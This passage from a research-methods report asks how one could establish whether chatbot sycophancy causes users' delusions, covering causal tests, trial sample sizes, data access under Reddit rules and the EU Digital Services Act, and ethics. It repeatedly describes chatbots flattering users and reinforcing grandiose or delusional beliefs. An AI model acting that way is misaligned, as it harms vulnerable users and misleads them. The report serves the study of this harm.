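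It is also unclear whether more use means a larger effect. In the experiments with students and with decision tasks, people who regularly used chatbots seemed less easily misled than others. But regular use for homework or office work is different from talking to an awakened persona all night. In OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional exchanges, and an average across ordinary regular users is a poor guide to effects on that group.

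The same problem makes null results less reassuring. If 1 user in 1,000 moved five standard deviations towards a delusion and nobody else moved, the average would change by only 0.005 standard deviations, which is too small for any experiment described here to detect. The experiments make it more plausible that sycophancy contributes to some delusions, especially by strengthening beliefs that people already hold, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

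Similar experiments would also be too small to study delusions by counting cases. Fewer than 9,000 people took part in all the sycophancy experiments described above, and many of them never talked to a sycophantic chatbot. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, one would expect fewer than one case among them. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of that risk. A company could include that many people in an A/B test, but a university laboratory could not.

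## What a credible causal study would need

Claims that sycophancy caused a rise in delusions will rest on weaker evidence until a company runs a trial large enough to count them. The tests below can help a reader judge those claims.

### Eight tests for a causal claim

| Test | What to look for | If the study fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured sycophancy | Scores for the versions people used, not just version names | Fatal to a claim about sycophancy, though a claim about the release as a whole may survive |
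| Outcome fixed in advance | A public plan from before anyone saw the results | Weakens the claim |
| Known moderation rules | Dates of all changes to rules and software | Fatal if the rules changed when the model did and nobody has reclassified the posts |
| Comparison group | Similar people whose chatbot did not change | Usually fatal for a gradual rise, less serious for a sudden one |
| Response that grows with dose | More cases where replies were more sycophantic | Weakens the claim |
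| Reversal | Fewer new cases after the company withdraws the model | Weakens the claim |
| Negative controls | No similar change in spam or other unrelated posts | Fatal if a control changed as much as the outcome; having no control only weakens the claim |
| Agreement across platforms | Similar changes on several forums | Weakens the claim, but fatal if one forum's gain was another's loss |

A flaw in a study is fatal when it leaves another explanation that fits the data equally well. Researchers who know only the version name can still show that a release changed what people wrote. But the April 2025 update also changed how ChatGPT used memory, so without sycophancy scores they could not attribute the change in what people wrote to flattery.

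Choosing the outcome after seeing the data is less serious because other researchers can test the same outcome on new data. Until they do, the result deserves little confidence. When there is no real effect, testing 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

An effect that grows with exposure to sycophancy is weaker evidence of causation than it looks, because users who ask leading questions draw more sycophantic replies. Comparing several model versions with different sycophancy scores avoids much of this problem. The most sycophantic version still might not produce the most cases, since very obvious flattery may put people off. If cases don't fall after sycophancy is reduced, that doesn't rule out a causal effect, because users can take a persona to another chatbot or copy one from a forum.

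The number of tests a study passes is a poor measure of its credibility, because a single alternative explanation can account for most of the results. For example, an update might make ChatGPT both more sycophantic and more likely to recommend LessWrong. Cases on LessWrong would then rise after the update, rise most among heavy users, and fall when OpenAI withdrew it, while spam stayed flat. The claim that sycophancy changed users' beliefs would pass most of the tests even if the update had changed nobody's beliefs. Only counts from other forums, or a direct check of what the chatbot recommended, would reveal the error.

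### A company trial with months of follow-up

The strongest feasible study is an A/B test that lasts for months and measures what users come to believe, as well as whether they like the model. It would have five steps:

1. Train two versions of one model that differ as little as possible except in sycophancy, and score both on long test conversations for sycophancy, warmth and accuracy.
2. Publish the main outcome and the planned analysis.
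3. Ask some users for permission to follow their forum accounts, before anyone knows which version they will get.
4. Randomly assign accounts to the two versions and keep them there for three months, applying any other product changes to both groups.
5. Move everyone to the same version for a final fortnight.

The last step deals with a problem in using later conversations as the outcome. A flattering chatbot may draw out ideas that a user would otherwise keep private, and a critical one may lead the user to drop the subject. The groups' messages could then differ even if their beliefs did not. Having everyone talk to the same model reduces this problem, although some users may still have learned to say less.

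The forum accounts provide evidence from outside ChatGPT, including about some people who stop using it. Researchers should compare everyone they assigned to each version, whether or not they stayed. If the less sycophantic version drove away its most grandiose users, those who remained would look healthier than the group as a whole.

Users in the two groups can also influence each other. Someone with the less sycophantic version may read manifestos by people with the more sycophantic one, or copy their prompts, which would make the measured effect too small. Assigning versions by country instead of by account would reduce this problem, but there are too few countries for a precise comparison.

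The study will need several clinicians to judge the conversations without knowing which version each user had. In OpenAI's review of how ChatGPT handled mental health conversations, clinicians disagreed up to 29% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. Clinicians may also disagree about whether a user is delusional.

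### How many users the trial needs

The number of users needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users with the outcome in the less and more sycophantic groups. As before, 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania gives a starting point. A 20% relative rise would bring the share to 0.084%, so

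n = 7.84 × 0.001539 / 0.00014² ≈ 616,000.

The trial would need about 1.2 million people, less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's users. The researchers would expect about 431 people with such signs in one group and 517 in the other. The table shows how many people the trial would need for different outcomes, also assuming a 20% rise.

| Outcome | Share in the less sycophantic group | Users needed per group |
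|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 287,000 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 616,000 |
| A rarer delusion, affecting 1 user in 10,000 | 0.01% | 4.3 million |

The attachment figure is also an OpenAI estimate for a single week. Over three months, more people would have at least one episode, so the study would need fewer users.

False alarms would increase the required sample size. In the earlier invented example, a detection system flagged 66 users in 100,000, of whom only 16 were real cases. If sycophancy raised the number of real cases by 20%, the number of flagged users would rise by only about 5%, and the trial would need more than 10 million people per group. If clinicians removed the false alarms, it would need about 2.7 million per group. The figure of 616,000 therefore assumes that sycophancy raises the whole measured share by 20%,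 including the false alarms.

The forum part of the trial would be much smaller. If 1% of users agreed to it, each group would have about 6,160 people, of whom only about four would probably show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is far too few cases to study delusions, but the groups would be large enough to detect a rise from 5% to about 6.2% in something more common, such as asking other people for advice.

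### What outsiders can do alone

Researchers outside the chatbot companies can show that posts on a forum changed on a particular date, or that flattery makes volunteers more confident. But they can't randomly assign ChatGPT's users to different versions, test versions that OpenAI has retired, or count people who became deluded and never posted. Working alone, they could therefore make a strong case that a particular update changed what people posted, but they probably couldn't establish how many delusions it caused.

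Researchers could do more with limited help from a company. OpenAI already releases many updates in stages. If it randomized the order and published the dates, outsiders could compare people who had received an update with people still waiting. The gap between stages would have to be longer than the usual delay before people post. Researchers would also need to know which version each person had, so OpenAI could record the exact version in every conversation that users export.

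Existing collections of exported conversations come mostly from people who felt harmed. A better study would recruit a broad range of ordinary users before a chatbot update and ask for their logs several months later. The researchers could then compare people who developed a grand belief with similar people who did not, using only the chatbot's replies from before the belief appeared. They would also need to account for users who invite flattery, for example by sending each user's messages to a single reference model and checking whether the original replies were more sycophantic than the reference model's.

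Moderators could help by sharing monthly counts under a common coding scheme, along with the dates of any rule changes. A study of one forum with 8 relevant posts a day could reliably detect a 50% rise over four days. Combining five such forums would reduce the effect of chance, so the study could detect a rise of about 22%, provided that the forums' counts fluctuate independently. The forums would also need a privacy-preserving way to recognise the same text in several moderation queues, so that one author who posts it to five forums is not counted as five cases.

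Recruiting forums takes time. Foote and colleagues approached the moderators of 58 Reddit communities for their trial on toxic comments, and seven communities agreed. Their moderators gave the researchers access to logs after discussing the study's risks and benefits.

### Access to company and Reddit data in 2026

When OpenAI published its estimate of users in crisis, Platformer hoped the company would release new figures within six months or a year, to see whether changes to the model had reduced harm. Regular figures would be of limited use unless OpenAI broke them down by model version.

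In November 2026, OpenAI began placing assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment and procedures for conflicts of interest and publication. A similar arrangement would let independent researchers analyse a sycophancy trial without taking private conversations off site.

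Researchers need Reddit's approval before they use its data service. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* forbids them to infer sensitive characteristics such as health, or to identify users by matching accounts with outside information. A study that labelled individual users as delusional would probably breach the ban on inferring health. Linking Reddit accounts to ChatGPT accounts might breach the ban on matching even if users had agreed, so the company trial would need Reddit's permission too. Coding the claims in a post without diagnosing its author is safer. Reddit's own research programme has admitted studies of health information and AI-generated content, according to OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program Is Growing*, so the subject isn't off limits.

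Researchers must also rerun their queries on the latest data so their findings reflect deletions. This protects users, but it can distort trends because older posts have had more time to disappear. If users deleted 2% of the remaining posts every month, only about 78% of posts from a year ago would be left. A steady 100 posts a month would look like a rise from 78 to 100. Researchers should ask Reddit whether they may keep anonymous monthly totals. They should also ask before using moderators' logs, because Reddit says moderators who build their own tools may use the data only for moderation.

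### Whether EU access rules reach chatbots

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and Reddit as a platform under the Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Both have until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations, so as of early December 2026 researchers can't yet use this route for either.

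It is unclear whether the rules cover ordinary chats. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, but a chatbot can talk to someone for weeks without searching the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision does not appear to separate the two functions, and they see a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. But they also mention Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. A request about replies that used web search probably has a stronger legal basis than one about an awakened persona.

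If the rules do cover chats, they could provide much of the missing evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data that approved researchers may request, including individual users' exposure histories, A/B test results, records of changes to moderation systems and archives of moderated posts. A company cannot automatically refuse a request because of its commercial interests, but it can object that the data do not exist. Researchers could therefore ask OpenAI for the results of an earlier test, but the rules would not oblige the company to run a new trial because they concern data sharing.

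To obtain non-public data, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study a systemic risk in the EU. Serious harm to mental well-being counts as such a risk, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Once researchers apply, the regulator in the country where the company is established has 80 working days to send the company a formal request or explain why it will not, though it can take longer if it gives reasons for the delay.

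Progress has been slow. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). One of the earliest, from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, concerned Google's AI Overviews. An EU official told Brandstätter (2026) that nobody had obtained any data by May (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Regulators had still not approved any application by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers must apply separately for each platform, so a study of ChatGPT users' Reddit posts would need two applications.

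Access to public data is simpler and does not require this approval process. It should be more useful for Reddit than for ChatGPT, where most conversations are private. From January, it may also help researchers who study risks in the EU and whom Reddit has turned down. In Britain, an expert taskforce found that researchers still face significant barriers to social media data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

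### Studying people in a crisis

Having legal access to a post doesn't mean researchers should trace its author. A stranger who contacts someone with paranoid beliefs and knows what they wrote on three forums may confirm their fear of being watched. It is usually better to ask moderators to pass on an invitation. Researchers also need a plan for posts that suggest immediate danger, including which clinician will review them and how quickly. A team that reads posts months later can't protect people this way and should not imply that it can.

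An ethics board classified *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* as not involving human subjects because the study did not intervene in the forum or try to identify anyone. That reasoning would not cover a study that contacts users or links their accounts. Someone who donates their chat history during a manic episode may regret it once they recover, so researchers could ask for consent again several weeks later and delete the data if the person no longer agrees.

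Quoting a post can identify its author even without a username, because anyone can paste the words into a search engine. Researchers can paraphrase the post, change incidental details and search for the new wording to check that it doesn't lead back to the original. Readers can't check a paraphrase, so it would help to let other researchers inspect the originals in a secure environment. If an author has deleted a post, a close paraphrase may still reveal something they chose to withdraw.

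### Assigning more flattery, or less

The most serious ethical objection to the company trial is that the company would knowingly give some users a more sycophantic model. If the assumed 20% rise were real, about 86 more people in that group of 616,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. Not all of them would be ill, but some might lose a job or a relationship, or stop taking their medication.

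Companies already change their models without knowing the effects, which is a good argument for testing updates they believe to be improvements. OpenAI released the April 2025 update to everyone after a small test, and a longer trial might have revealed harm while exposing far fewer people. But this argument does not justify making a chatbot more flattering to see which users become deluded. Users have also objected to much milder experiments. For a week in 2012, Facebook showed nearly 700,000 people fewer positive or negative posts without asking them, and there was an outcry when the results appeared two years later.

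A company can avoid most of this objection by keeping one group on the current model and giving the other a less sycophantic version. To detect a fall from 0.07% to 0.056%, the trial would need about 504,000 people per group, fewer than before. If the fall were real, about 71 fewer people in the second group would show such signs. The trial would also test whether making today's chatbot less sycophantic would help, though it could not measure how much harm the April update did.

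Withholding the new version from half the participants can be justified even if the company expects it to be safer, because the benefit is uncertain. Some users may lose a source of comfort, and others may move to a more flattering chatbot. If the company would release the new version in stages anyway, choosing the order at random does not lengthen the average wait. Independent clinicians should monitor both groups and be able to stop the trial, and everyone should receive the better version once the result is clear.

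Participants should know they are in a trial, but they could agree to try one of two conversational styles without learning which they had. After the April update, OpenAI said it planned to let users opt in to an early "alpha" test of some models, and it could randomise those volunteers. They might be less vulnerable than other users, so the trial could underestimate the benefit of reducing sycophancy.
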